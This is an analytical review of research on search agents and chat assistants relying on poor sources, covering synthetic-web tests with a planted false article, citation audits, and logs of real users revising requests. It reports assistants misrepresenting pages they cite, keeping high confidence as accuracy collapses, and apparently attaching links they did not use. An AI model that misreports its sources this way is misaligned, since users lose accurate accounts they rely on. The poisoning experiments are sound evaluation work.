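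But the effect may not extend to every model. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) repeated claims within a simulated news feed and had four models rate them. Gemma 3 4B rated repeated claims as truer, while Qwen2.5 7B rated them higher on every quality, not only truth. Llama 3.1 8B showed a small rise in truth ratings. GPT-5 nano showed no rise and was mildly sceptical of repeated content. Three of the four are small models of the generation that Schuster and colleagues tested, so their results are a poor basis for predicting how current commercial models behave.

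### One false article at the top of the results

A forced-choice test gives the model both claims. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *The Synthetic Web*, tested agents that had to find the claims themselves. They generated four small imitation webs, each with about 20 sites and a mix of news, blogs and research pages, and wrote 587 questions with known answers. They discarded questions that a strong model could answer without searching. Agents could search and open articles almost without limit, and had to state their confidence in each answer.

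In the second condition, the researchers placed one plausible but false article at the top of the agent's first search results. Everything else remained available. Each model answered every question ten times in each condition:

| Model | Correct, ordinary search | Correct, false article on top | Tool calls, ordinary search | Tool calls, false article on top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 6.45 | 6.61 |
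| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 3.88 | 4.23 |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 1.83 | 1.86 |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 1.14 | 1.13 |

Two smaller models hardly ever searched and got almost nothing right, with or without the false article. People who tried a small sample of the questions scored 98% with ordinary search results and 93% with the false article, so the task was feasible.

The agents barely searched more when the false article was present. GPT-4o averaged little more than one call per question, counting both searches and opened articles, so on at least half of the questions it must have answered from titles and snippets alone or without searching. An agent that stops after the first result may never see a contradiction, so flat search effort doesn't prove that it ignored one.

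The models' stated confidence did not fall as much as their accuracy. Expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between that confidence and the share of correct answers, rose from 0.30 to 0.64 for GPT-5 and from 0.34 to 0.65 for o1. If the models were overconfident at every confidence level, adding this error to the accuracy gives the average confidence. GPT-5's average confidence would then have fallen from about 95% to 82% while its accuracy fell by 47 points. o1's would have stayed at about 73%, so neither model would have given users much warning of the added errors.

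Shah and Ozgur hypothesize that "positional anchoring", an excessive reliance on whatever ranks first, caused the collapse, but they never tested the same article in fifth place. They also tailored the article to the question's topic, which may have made it persuasive in any position. By design, 43% of the sites had low credibility, and every topic came with some misinformation, so the paper is not quite right to describe the test as one false article among thousands of truthful ones. GPT-5 scored 65% while searching a web that already contained misinformation. The experiment therefore shows that adding one prominent false article tailored to the topic does great additional harm.

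### Why searching agents use sources they would reject in a forced choice

The two sets of results don't contradict each other, because choosing between sources is a different task from searching for them. In a forced choice, the model is told that there are two claims, sees both and can read who made each. A searching agent has to discover the conflict itself, and may stop searching before it does. Rank, labels, repetition and early stopping could each explain part of the difference in results, but researchers have tested some of these much more than others.

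The most direct test is of **rank**. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave ten recent models a first page of results with one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. They changed only the order of the right and wrong documents. With the wrong document on top, the models gave the wrong answer more often, by 7.6 percentage points for GLM-5, 26 for Claude Opus 5, 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 66 for MiniMax M2.5. The effect was statistically detectable in nine models, and missing responses made the tenth, Claude Fable 5, impossible to judge. When the models received all the evidence in full, without searching, order made no detectable difference for nine of the ten.

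The comparison between searching and reading is imperfect because the searching agents could see less of the evidence. They had three tool calls, so after one search they could open at most two documents. In the printed example, the full evidence contains three documents for the right answer and two for the wrong one, while the first page shows one of each. A model given all the evidence could therefore have followed the majority. The design also doesn't ensure that the right document is the more credible one. In the same example, the wrong name comes from the event's own bulletin and the right one from a page of recollections. The experiment shows that position influences a searching agent, but not that position overrides a credible source.

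**Source labels** clearly affect search agents, at least when they choose products. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search the real web for shopping items, hotels and academic papers. Every model favoured some websites over others, even when items met the same requirements and appeared in the same position. When an item from a favoured site met one requirement fewer than an item from a disfavoured site, and the agent picked only one of the two, it picked the favoured site's item about two-thirds of the time. Hiding site names and addresses weakened the preference, and putting a favoured site's name on an item made agents choose it more often.

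Agents therefore still notice sources when they search, but the labels they find are probably sometimes uninformative. A model can tell from the name "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights" what kind of source it is, even though the place is imaginary. A site in the synthetic web, however, has no reputation outside it, so an agent must infer its credibility largely from what it publishes. Shah and Ozgur left out sites of middling credibility because models in pilot runs could not tell them from the others. Schuster and colleagues found weaker preferences for attributed information when they removed mentions of sources from the instructions and from the unattributed tables.

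Explicit reliability ratings can also change a model's verdict. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) swapped the "high" and "low" ratings of the evidence and left all texts and publishers' names unchanged. In one example, the model went from a verdict held with 95% confidence to "not enough information" and requested more searching. Adding such ratings to the synthetic web would show how much of the collapse they prevent, but nobody appears to have done this.

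Forced-choice experiments provide a strong test of **repetition**, but the evidence from research agents is only observational. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) traced how six research agents used the passages they retrieved. The 100 questions in their benchmark, DeepHalluBench, are deliberately hard. Two other agents had done badly on 75 of them, and the other 25 have no answer. The researchers grouped passages with similar content. Among the most relevant quarter of the groups, the agents ignored 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones, which the paper calls a bias towards frequently repeated evidence. Repetition is unlikely to have caused the synthetic-web failures, because the researchers in that study added only one article.

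Part of that difference may come from how use was counted. A group counts as used if the agent drew on any passage in it, so a group of ten is more likely to count than a group of two, even if the agent picks passages at random. The same study found that agents used far fewer passages from late in their research than from early on, although the late ones were sometimes more relevant. This could mean that agents favor their early findings, but they may also need less new material once they have the main facts.

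DeepHalluBench measures how well agents use evidence and also one form of misreading, which is failing to research every condition in the request. Agents that did well on one measure did not necessarily do well on the other. Salesforce's agent neglected the most conditions (28%) but had the best score for using relevant passages, while OpenAI's neglected only 4% and scored considerably worse on passages. However, the requests never changed, and the passage score measures relevance rather than credibility.

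**Early stopping** is the cause that intuition favours, and the evidence for it is mixed. In the experiment by Xiao and Yu, Claude Opus 5 never gave the wrong answer in the 58 trials where it opened the right document despite its lower rank, and did so in 43% of the 142 trials where it left it unopened. More reading might well have helped. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the right document in 193 of 200 trials and still gave the wrong answer in 69% of those. For that model the trouble came after reading. (The agents decided for themselves what to open, so these figures compare different kinds of trial.)

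*Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the only study that changed the stopping rule. It scores each document from +1, if it fully supports a claim, to −1, if it fully opposes it, and compares the average for all available documents with the average for those the agent read. If six of ten documents fully support a claim and four fully oppose it, the overall average is 0.2. If the agent reads only three of the supporting documents and one of the opposing ones, the average is 0.5, and its report can cite all four accurately but still overstate the support for the claim.

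In one experiment, two older open models each searched for evidence on 200 medical questions. Either the model selected the documents or they were drawn at random, and the search ended either when the model chose or after ten rounds. Models that chose when to stop did so after about five rounds. Over three repetitions, the effect of the model's selection on a given question was fairly repeatable, with a correlation of about 0.68 (1 is perfect agreement), but the effect of its stopping was not, with a correlation of about 0.10. Stopping early thus seems to distort the evidence without consistently favouring one side, though an agent that stops early can still miss a crucial document.

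In a separate test with a public research agent, Xiao and colleagues reversed the ranking of the same documents for 36 debatable claims. After the agent had read two documents, the average evidence it had seen differed by 0.58 between the two rankings, on a scale two points wide. The size of that shift reflects the design as much as the agent, because the replacement search tool picked documents at random with probabilities based on rank, and the researchers chose how strongly rank counted. Because the study also weights all documents equally, it can show that a search was one-sided, but not that the agent preferred bad sources to good ones.

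### A user's guess can steer the search

What the user writes can also determine which evidence an agent finds. In another part of their study, Xiao and Yu added a wrong guess to some questions. The user said they believed a certain person was the answer but weren't sure, and asked the agent to check. Accuracy fell by 43.5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 42 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss.

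The two GPT models failed mostly while searching, before they read any documents. When the question included a guess, Luna's searches returned a document contradicting it 55.5 points less often, probably in part because the agent put the guessed name into its queries and the search tool matched on words. Claude Haiku 4.5 found and opened opposing documents about as often as without the guess, but its accuracy still fell 15 points. Instructing the models to look for evidence against the leading answer helped several of them, but MiniMax M2.5 became 10.5 points less accurate even though it opened more opposing documents.

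The agents in this test had not misread the request, since the user had asked them to check that name. But a guess stays in the context after the user drops it, just as a cancelled price limit does. If an agent kept searching for the abandoned name, intent drift would lead directly to one-sided evidence. Xiao and Yu's users never withdraw their guess, so this link remains untested.

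## Audits of the sources that deployed assistants cite

Experiments with invented sources let researchers control everything about a page, but people who use ChatGPT or Perplexity get answers based on real web pages. In an audit, researchers put questions to the deployed assistant and examine the pages it cites. Audits provide evidence about reliance on poor sources but little about misread requests, because auditors nearly always ask a single question with no follow-up. One audit comes closer to connecting the two failures, since its simulated users asked about the same claims both as sceptics and as believers.

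### How auditors arrive at a percentage

Auditors choose questions, submit them to each assistant and collect the links in the answers. They then rate each link, often by looking up the site in an existing list, and calculate what share of the links is credible.

Every step involves choices that affect the result. Questions about rumours lead to different pages from questions about laptops, and an assistant's website may not behave like its API, the channel through which other programs use the model. No list covers the whole web either, so the auditors have to decide what to do with sites that nobody has rated. Suppose two assistants each cite ten pages:

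| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Credible sites | 6 | 7 |
| Non-credible sites | 1 | 2 |
| Unrated sites | 3 | 1 |
| Credible share, leaving out unrated sites | 6/7 = 86% | 7/9 = 78% |
| Credible share, counting all sites | 6/10 = 60% | 7/10 = 70% |

A is better by the first calculation and B by the second. Leaving out the unrated sites amounts to assuming that they are about as good as the rated ones. Counting them in the total treats every unrated site as doubtful, which is too strict for a local hospital's site but about right for a content farm.

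### Site ratings in the October 2025 audit

*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* tested assistants on 100 claims from the files of fact-checking organisations, 20 each on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local matters in various countries. The researchers worded each claim in six ways and entered each version automatically into the assistants' public websites, which gave about 600 chats per assistant. Most of the credibility ratings came from Media Bias/Fact Check, which covers around 8,000 sites. The researchers classed government sites and research publications as credible and social media as mixed.

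| Assistant | Credible citations (%) | Non-credible citations (%) | Sources per chat | Chats citing a disinformation site (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.2 | 2.3 | 14 | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 71.4 | 2.0 | 20 | 15 |
| Perplexity | 86.3 | 0.7 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0 | 1.1 | 8 | 4 |

The two rates do not add up to 100% because sites with a mixed record count toward neither. The paper is also unclear about whether unrated sites count toward the total. The main text excludes them, but the formula in the appendix gives them the same score as mixed sites, which would include them. Qwen Chat cited the largest share of unrated sites, so its ranking depends most on which method was used.

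The assistants rarely cited non-credible sites on health questions but did so more often on climate change and the war. The highest rate was GPT-4o's 4.6% on the war. Together, the four assistants cited about 130 disinformation sources on that topic, roughly three-quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets such as News Pravda.

A low rate of bad citations can still affect many users. GPT-5 cited a disinformation site in about one chat in seven, partly because it cited so many sites. Qwen Chat did so less often, but in its answers that included at least one non-credible source, around 60% of the factual statements relied on such sources. Qwen Chat's answers averaged only 124 words, so they had few other sources to draw on.

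The choice of claims probably raised the share of unreliable citations in some ways and lowered it in others. Rumours attract unreliable pages, but fact-checkers had already written about every claim, and their sites supplied 16 to 35% of the citations. There may be no fact-check to cite when someone asks about a sleep supplement. The researchers also acknowledge that Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings may reflect regional or cultural biases, and a rating for a whole site doesn't reflect differences in quality between its articles.

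### Asking as a believer

In half the prompts, the simulated user was a fact-checker who wanted to verify the claim. In the other half, the user believed the claim and wanted confirmation, or asked a question that assumed it was true. If an assistant responds to a believer by looking for pages that support the claim, its reading of the user affects its choice of sources.

| Assistant | Non-credible, fact-checker (%) | Non-credible, believer (%) | Credible, fact-checker (%) | Credible, believer (%) |
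|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.81 | 2.73 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5 | 1.87 | 2.20 | 72.8 | 69.9 |
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.63 | 86.3 | 86.3 |
| Qwen Chat | 1.03 | 1.10 | 81.1 | 78.9 |

The believer's wording changed the sources slightly, if at all. GPT-4o's rise in non-credible citations is about 1.6 standard errors, and GPT-5's fall in credible ones is about 1.8, so neither would pass the usual test of significance. These estimates use the published margins of error and treat the two sets of chats as independent. Both users asked about the same claims, so a claim-by-claim comparison might detect a small effect. The share of GPT-4o's statements that non-credible sources supported barely changed, from 1.15% to 1.16%. These figures are too weak to support the researchers' conclusion that believers' questions "amplify risks".

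A user's wrong guess did far more harm in Xiao and Yu's experiment, where the guessed name probably entered the search terms. A believer and a sceptic asking about the same rumour would probably prompt much the same searches, which on the real web also bring up fact-checks. Some of the believers were not wrong, because a few of the claims are at least partly true, such as the claim that vitamin A helps to prevent and treat measles in children.

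The audit could also have missed an assistant looking for credible pages that favour the user's view, since this would not change the credibility rate. None of the simulated believers changed their mind partway through a chat, so the comparison can't show whether an abandoned belief continues to affect the search.

### GPT-5 moves from last to first

A site rating doesn't measure whether a page is up to date or answers the question. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored the cited pages themselves in *SourceBench*. They put 100 questions to eight language models, three search tools built for AI systems and Google Search, and collected 3,996 sources. The questions came in equal numbers from collections on shopping, fact-checking, multi-step research, debatable issues and the kinds of questions people ask on Quora.

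A language model gave each page a mark from 1 to 5 on eight measures. Three concern content: relevance (R), factual accuracy (F) and neutrality (N). The other five are freshness, clear ownership, an accountable author, the standing of the site and a readable layout. If M is the sum of those five, the overall score is

Score = 100 × [1.5 × (R + F + N) + M] / 47.5

GPT-5's content marks add up to 13.24 and its other marks to 22.47, so its score is 100 × (19.86 + 22.47)/47.5, or about 89. These are some of the results:

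| System | Relevance | Factual accuracy | Standing of the site | Overall score | Rank of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.92 | 4.77 | 4.74 | 89.1 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.33 | 4.51 | 4.33 | 83.4 | 2 |
| Gensee (search tool) | 4.44 | 4.43 | 4.10 | 81.8 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.21 | 4.22 | 4.08 | 81.3 | 5 |
| Google Search, top five results | 3.95 | 4.22 | 4.23 | 79.9 | 7 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 3.69 | 4.08 | 4.18 | 78.5 | 10 |
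| Tavily (search tool) | 3.55 | 4.07 | 4.16 | 78.3 | 12 |

Google's ordinary results were about as good as the sources that most of the AI systems cited. GPT-5 is clearly ahead, but only 5 points separate second place from last, equivalent to a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. The scoring model's marks differed from those of two graduate students by an average of 0.37 points for accuracy and 0.91 for freshness. Random errors largely cancel out over hundreds of pages, but a consistent bias toward one style of page would not. The comparison with the students used only 45 pages, and the researchers took the model's examples from the same pages, so agreement on new pages may be lower. One of the researchers works for Gensee, whose tool came third.

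Jin and colleagues observe that GPT-5 shared the fewest sources with Google's first five pages of results and Tavily the most, and they infer that AI search finds good evidence that keyword search ranks low. The systems in between don't fit this explanation very well. Gemini 3 Pro shared 21% of its sources with Google but came eighth, while Claude shared 37% and came fifth.

The two audits rank GPT-5 and Perplexity in almost opposite ways. GPT-5 was last of four in October 2025 and first of twelve in *SourceBench*, while Perplexity went from first to tenth. The audits used different questions and measures, and they tested different versions under the same product name. For Perplexity, the earlier audit tested the website and the later one the Sonar Pro model. GPT-5's mode may also matter. In the October audit, its "thinking" mode switched on automatically in 58 of 600 chats, and 85.8% of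 the citations in those chats were credible, compared with 69.8% in the rest. Those chats may have involved different questions, but 85.8% is almost exactly Perplexity's level.

### Good sources that the answer misstates

GPT-5 also chose sources well in the much larger audit by Seo and colleagues, but it often misreported them. The audit used 11,200 questions on subjects where companies have an interest in influencing the answer, taken from 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Ten models from five providers answered every question within the same 15 days. The researchers then fetched the cited pages and rated 761,495 citations for purpose, suitability and fidelity.

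Overall, 30.6% of citations misrepresented the cited page, 27.1% pointed to a type of source that did not suit the subject, and 5.1% had a mismatch of purpose. Blogs and social media supplied 29% of the citations and company pages 21%, compared with 17.5% from official institutions and 9% from research. For most models, the share of unsuitable sources was nearly twice as high in fields such as medicine and finance, where bad advice does the most harm, as in other fields.

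| Model | Citations to unsuitable sources (%) | Citations that misrepresent the page (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.0 | 42.3 |
| Claude Haiku | 30.1 | 12.3 |

Seo and colleagues report that models that choose suitable sources tend to distort them, and that no model did well at both choosing sources and reporting them accurately. One possible reason is that official documents are long and cautious, whereas a blog post may state its conclusion in a sentence that is easy to repeat correctly. However, the evidence comes from five providers, and models from the same provider behave alike, so there are few independent cases.

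The claim that the audit's failure rates are conservative is more convincing for suitability than for fidelity. The researchers could fetch only 58% of the distinct pages, and many of the missing ones were forums, which often count as unsuitable, so the audit may undercount unsuitable sources. But a faithful citation could look invented if the page had changed since the model read it, or if the researchers' program could not retrieve all of its text.

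They also attribute 88 to 96% of the differences in quality between models to the provider, and suspect that each company's search system is responsible. If the calculation uses one rate per model, as it appears to, grouping the models into five pairs at random would account for 44% of the variation on average. The provider effect is still large, but it doesn't show that the search system is the cause, because models from one company also have similar training and instructions.

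In a more direct test, Jin and colleagues kept the model and swapped the search tool, using two versions of DeepSeek 3.2. Replacing Tavily with Gensee raised the version without reasoning from 70.1 to 76.0 but lowered the version with reasoning from 75.8 to 74.1. They conclude that good search can substitute for reasoning, but their totals don't follow from the formula above. When the scores are recomputed with it, the version without reasoning gets 79.0 with Tavily and 85.4 with Gensee, and the version with reasoning gets 85.6 and 83.4. The best two combinations are therefore about equal, and adding reasoning to the weakest one helped about as much as switching it to Gensee.

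Answers with more links give users more chances to meet a bad one. Claude Sonnet misrepresented only 13.1% of the pages it cited, but it gave nearly 13 citations per answer, and 63% of its answers contained at least one such error. Counting all three kinds of failure, 71% to 96% of answers had at least one flawed citation, depending on the model. The paper's abstract gives the upper figure as a share of users, but the researchers counted answers. This measure penalises assistants for citing a lot, so it can't show by itself that users would be better off with fewer links.

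### AI-generated pages outside the familiar sites

An assistant that cites a page written by another language model may repeat that model's errors. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) looked for such pages among the citations of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They asked 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, collected 26,266 distinct sources and could extract text from 19,154 of them. Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated writing, classified 3,056 of these (about 16%) as AI-generated.

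Copilot had the highest share, 27.8%, followed by Gemini with 14.7%, Perplexity with 9.4% and ChatGPT with 7.3%. Allaham and Diakopoulos say they calculated these shares from all the sources each product cited, including those they couldn't read. Calculated that way, the overall share would be 3,056/26,266, or 11.6%. The result depends on how unreadable pages are handled, just as it depended on how unrated sites were handled in the invented example.

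The detector, Pangram, also missed 31% of 105 articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated text, assuming that all of the articles really were AI-generated. If it misses the same share elsewhere and never flags human writing, about 23% of readable pages would be AI-generated. Allaham and Diakopoulos therefore treat the 16% it flagged as a lower bound.

They acknowledge that AI-generated text is not necessarily bad. A hospital may draft a leaflet with a language model and have a doctor correct it. Their figure therefore describes how the pages were written, not whether they are reliable.

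The 25 most-cited sites, which include Wikipedia and several government sites, received almost 24% of all citations but accounted for only 2.9% of the AI-generated sources. The other AI-generated sources were scattered over thousands of little-known sites, most of which the assistants cited once or twice. For the 712 questions alone, the assistants cited 7,675 different sites, nearly as many as Media Bias/Fact Check rates in total. An audit that leaves out unrated sites may therefore miss many of the pages that most need checking.

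Most of the political and health questions came from a collection of real conversations with AI search systems, some of them several turns long. Allaham and Diakopoulos split those conversations into separate questions and asked each one alone, so a follow-up such as "and for children?" would lose its subject. Replaying the conversations in order could have shown whether sources get worse as a request develops.

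### Checks by broadcasters and fact-checkers

News organisations run their own tests, usually on topical questions and with journalists as judges. Columbia University's Tow Center ran an early one in March 2025, when assistants often guessed if they could not answer accurately. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, ran the largest, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), with 22 media organisations in 18 countries and 14 languages. Journalists assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news.

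According to the EBU and BBC, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, and sourcing was the most common cause. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) puts the share with sourcing problems at 31%. Gemini had serious sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with less than 25% for each of the other assistants, according to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*. Sourcing problems include missing, misleading or incorrect attribution, so an answer that credits the BBC with something it never reported has a sourcing problem even though the BBC is a credible source.

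The results become outdated quickly. The BBC compared answers about its own journalism with those from its earlier study, published in February 2025, and found that the share with significant problems had dropped from 51% to 37%. The EBU wanted to repeat the research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, but in July 2026 it was still quoting the 2025 figures.

A more recent test, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), compares assistants with the search engines people would otherwise use. The American broadcaster and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote one neutral and one leading question about each. For example, one leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a Ukrainian monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Six chatbots debunked the stories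 about three-quarters of the time. Complete failures were less common for chatbots than for search engines, even though a search engine counted as failing only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both the chatbots and the search engines.

The chatbots nevertheless cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as the search results linked to them. Citing such a site is not always a mistake. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT replied that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. In a separate test by NewsGuard, DeepSeek answered a similar question in Mandarin by citing the Russian outlet Sputnik to support the false claim. A citation count would score the two answers about the same. The same caution applies to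 Reporters Without Borders' finding that chatbots pass on material from banned Russian media, reported in Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026).

An auditor who rates only the source an assistant names can also mistake an impostor for a respectable publication. When asked about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the story to the French magazine *Le Point*. The story came from a video that imitated the magazine, which had published nothing of the kind.

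Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI study in which 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% of those answers contained factual errors, but the 90% figure doesn't show how many of the other failures involved a poor source.

Companies often object that the testers asked unusual questions or used the wrong version of the product. Google called NPR's questions "rare", which is fair. Auditors deliberately choose questions likely to cause failures, so a failure rate on propaganda doesn't show how often ordinary answers fail. Google raised the objection about versions after the British fact-checking charity Full Fact reported 39 major errors in August 2026. Full Fact had tested through APIs, and Google replied that the Gemini models it used were out of date and that the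 Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims. Full Fact also didn't report how many questions it asked in total, so its count yields no error rate. Most of the errors concerned the origin of images and videos, but in one case a Gemini model correctly denied a rumour about Prince William, then made a false claim about King Charles and linked to fake news articles as evidence.

### Whether the cited page shaped the answer

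An audit records which links appear beside an answer, but the model may have written the same answer without them. When Seo and colleagues asked ten models about vitamin A in fish oil, all of them reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and represented its page correctly, while Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs and misrepresented most of them. The agreement suggests that some of the models answered from their training and added links they had not used. In Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit, 8.8% of answers had no citations.

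NPR found that Claude cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed to debunk a false story than when it succeeded. Those sources may have misled Claude. Alternatively, reliable outlets may have published little about the stories it failed to debunk, which could explain both the citations and the failures.

Full Fact came closer to testing influence by asking its questions just before and just after publishing a fact-check. Several assistants corrected their answers and cited the new article. Grok, for instance, had accepted an AI-generated picture of burning ambulances as real, but rejected it once the fact-check was online. Other errors remained, and two Gemini models still treated a fake photograph of the Earth as real. The timing and the citations make it likely that the new page caused at least some of the corrections, but answers also change for no visible reason. For *Wrong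 on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact staff put the same 22 questions to several chatbots every day for ten weeks, and in a handful of cases a chatbot answered inconsistently. Separating a page's influence from this variation would take many runs with the page available and many with it blocked, which an auditor can't arrange from outside the product.

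## Logs and interviews from real use

Logs record what people and agents do in real use, whereas auditors write their own questions and most experiments on changing requests use a program to play the user. Chat and coding logs provide evidence about misread requests, and users' votes on search answers provide it about sources. The largest log of agents' searches contains no user messages or ratings of pages, so it can't be used to measure either failure directly. A small set of interviews touches on both misread requests and poor sources.

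### How simulated users differ from people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people replace the simulated customer in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. They then had 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 tasks, with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. Simulators also put more details into each message and used less accusatory language.

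The participants were playing a role too, with written instructions that fixed the customer's goal. The comparison therefore covers how people express a request, but not how often they change it. The success rates also appear to come from τ-bench's automatic check, which is a poor guide to what users think. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for τ-bench's retail tasks. The agent succeeded more often with simulated users than with these people on moderately difficult tasks, but less often on hard ones. Replacing one simulator with another changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 points.

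Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 real chats and had models simulate users pursuing the same tasks in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while GPT-5.2, playing a character suited to the task, wrote 2,102. Most simulated users also gave more praise and more personal background. The researchers chose only chats with at least four turns on a single task and sometimes cut turns that strayed from it, so their real conversations contain fewer switches between tasks than ordinary use.

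These findings apply only partly to the simulations of changing requests. Laban and colleagues told their simulated user to be terse, so wordiness is not a problem there. Tack and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users all write in much the same style, without typing errors, and make only one change per message. A real user may correct a detail and switch tasks in the same sentence, which is probably harder to follow. Real users' complaints may offset some of that difficulty.

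For coding, *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) built user simulators from recordings of developers at work. A judging model rated the best simulator's replies 53.2 out of 100 for similarity to the developer's actual next message. Over three consecutive replies, the score fell to 44.9. The paper gives no score for two real developers replying to the same agent, so it is hard to know how high a simulator could realistically score. In 52% of replays, the simulator at least once asked for work that the real user had never requested.

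*SWE-Together* (2026) seems to contradict this, because human annotators could not reliably distinguish its simulated sessions from real ones. But when Kim and colleagues ran that simulator with new agents, it merely went along with the agent at some point in 96% of replays. Both results can be true because a simulator that sends "Continue" whenever the agent departs from the script can sound human without behaving like the person in the recording. *SimulatorArena* (2025) presents simulators as an effective, low-cost substitute for real users in evaluating assistants. That may be true for comparing assistants even if the simulated failure rates are inaccurate.

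### How often people revise or correct a request

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o classify user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. Leaving out opening messages, their figures give this breakdown:

| Follow-up message | Share |
|---|---|
| New request | 55% |
| Another attempt at the earlier request, with feedback or more detail | 36% |
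| The same request repeated | 7% |
| Praise | 2% |

After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were new attempts with feedback. This pattern is not typical of chats in general, because long conversations probably include many in which the early answers disappointed the user.

The categories also don't correspond to reveals, revisions and switches. An added detail, a changed detail and a complaint all count as feedback, while "new request" covers related tasks, unrelated topics and thorough rewordings. The log therefore shows that people often rework a request, but not how often they take something back. The chats are also old. They date from April 2023 to May 2024 and mostly involve GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026).

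*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding agent sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The developers pushed back against the agent's output in 45.7% of turns and interrupted it in another 4.5%.

Few of the users who pushed back seem to have changed their goal. A language model assigned each session to one of four user types. "Mind changers", who redirect the goal partway through, accounted for 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0% of the others. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who wants the same thing throughout and keeps correcting the agent. Benchmarks in which every user revises or withdraws several conditions may therefore test a less common situation, although a single label per session would miss small revisions that left the main goal unchanged.

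Pushback also doesn't always mean that the agent misread the request. When a developer reports that a test still fails, the agent may have understood the task but written faulty code. Baumann and colleagues read the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings and found two common patterns. In one, the user stopped the agent before it had produced anything useful. In the other, the agent did work unrelated to the request, which is the clearest sign of misreading in the data. The developers are early adopters who work on public projects, so other users may correct their agents more or less often.

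In *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), students whose requests ChatGPT had misread replied with corrections like "no i mean without using boolean" and "i meant Hammett: 'Crooked Souls'". Each message gives the right condition, but the model has to work out which part of its answer to discard. Tack and colleagues' simulated users announce their corrections more formally.

Logs don't record what users had in mind, so it is harder to determine how often people leave a request incomplete. The 34% figure for how often people conveyed a whole task comes from hired annotators who had the full instructions in front of them, not from ordinary users. Laban and colleagues also cite a study of conversation logs in which people were 15 times as likely as models to ask a follow-up question. Baumann and colleagues likewise found that coding agents rarely stop to ask questions, so users often have to notice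 what is missing themselves.

### Fourteen million searches without a user

*Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) studied 14.44 million requests that outside agents sent to DeepResearchGym, a research search service, between June and December 2025. Each record contains a query, a time, an internet address and a few settings, but nothing that shows which queries belong together. Agents often send several queries at once, so the researchers couldn't group them just by splitting the log at each pause.

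Instead, the researchers used GPT-5 nano to label whether the two queries in each of about 200,000 pairs served the same research question, and trained a small classifier on the labels. The classifier matched GPT-5 nano's labels on 94% of pairs it had not seen. The researchers then added each query to the best-matching open session from the same address, or started a new session if no match was good enough or more than ten minutes had passed.

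This produced 3.97 million sessions. Almost half (48%) contain a single query, and 90% of the rest contain ten or fewer. Within sessions, 89% of queries follow the previous one in under a minute. The researchers also classified how each query differed from the one before:

| Change | Example from the log | Share of steps | New words found in earlier results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | "Headquarters of Oberoi Hotels", then "Parent company of Oberoi Hotels" | 37.1% | 69.6% |
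| Repetition | "Handi-Snacks parent company", then "Who owns Handi-Snacks" | 32.2% | 20.9% |
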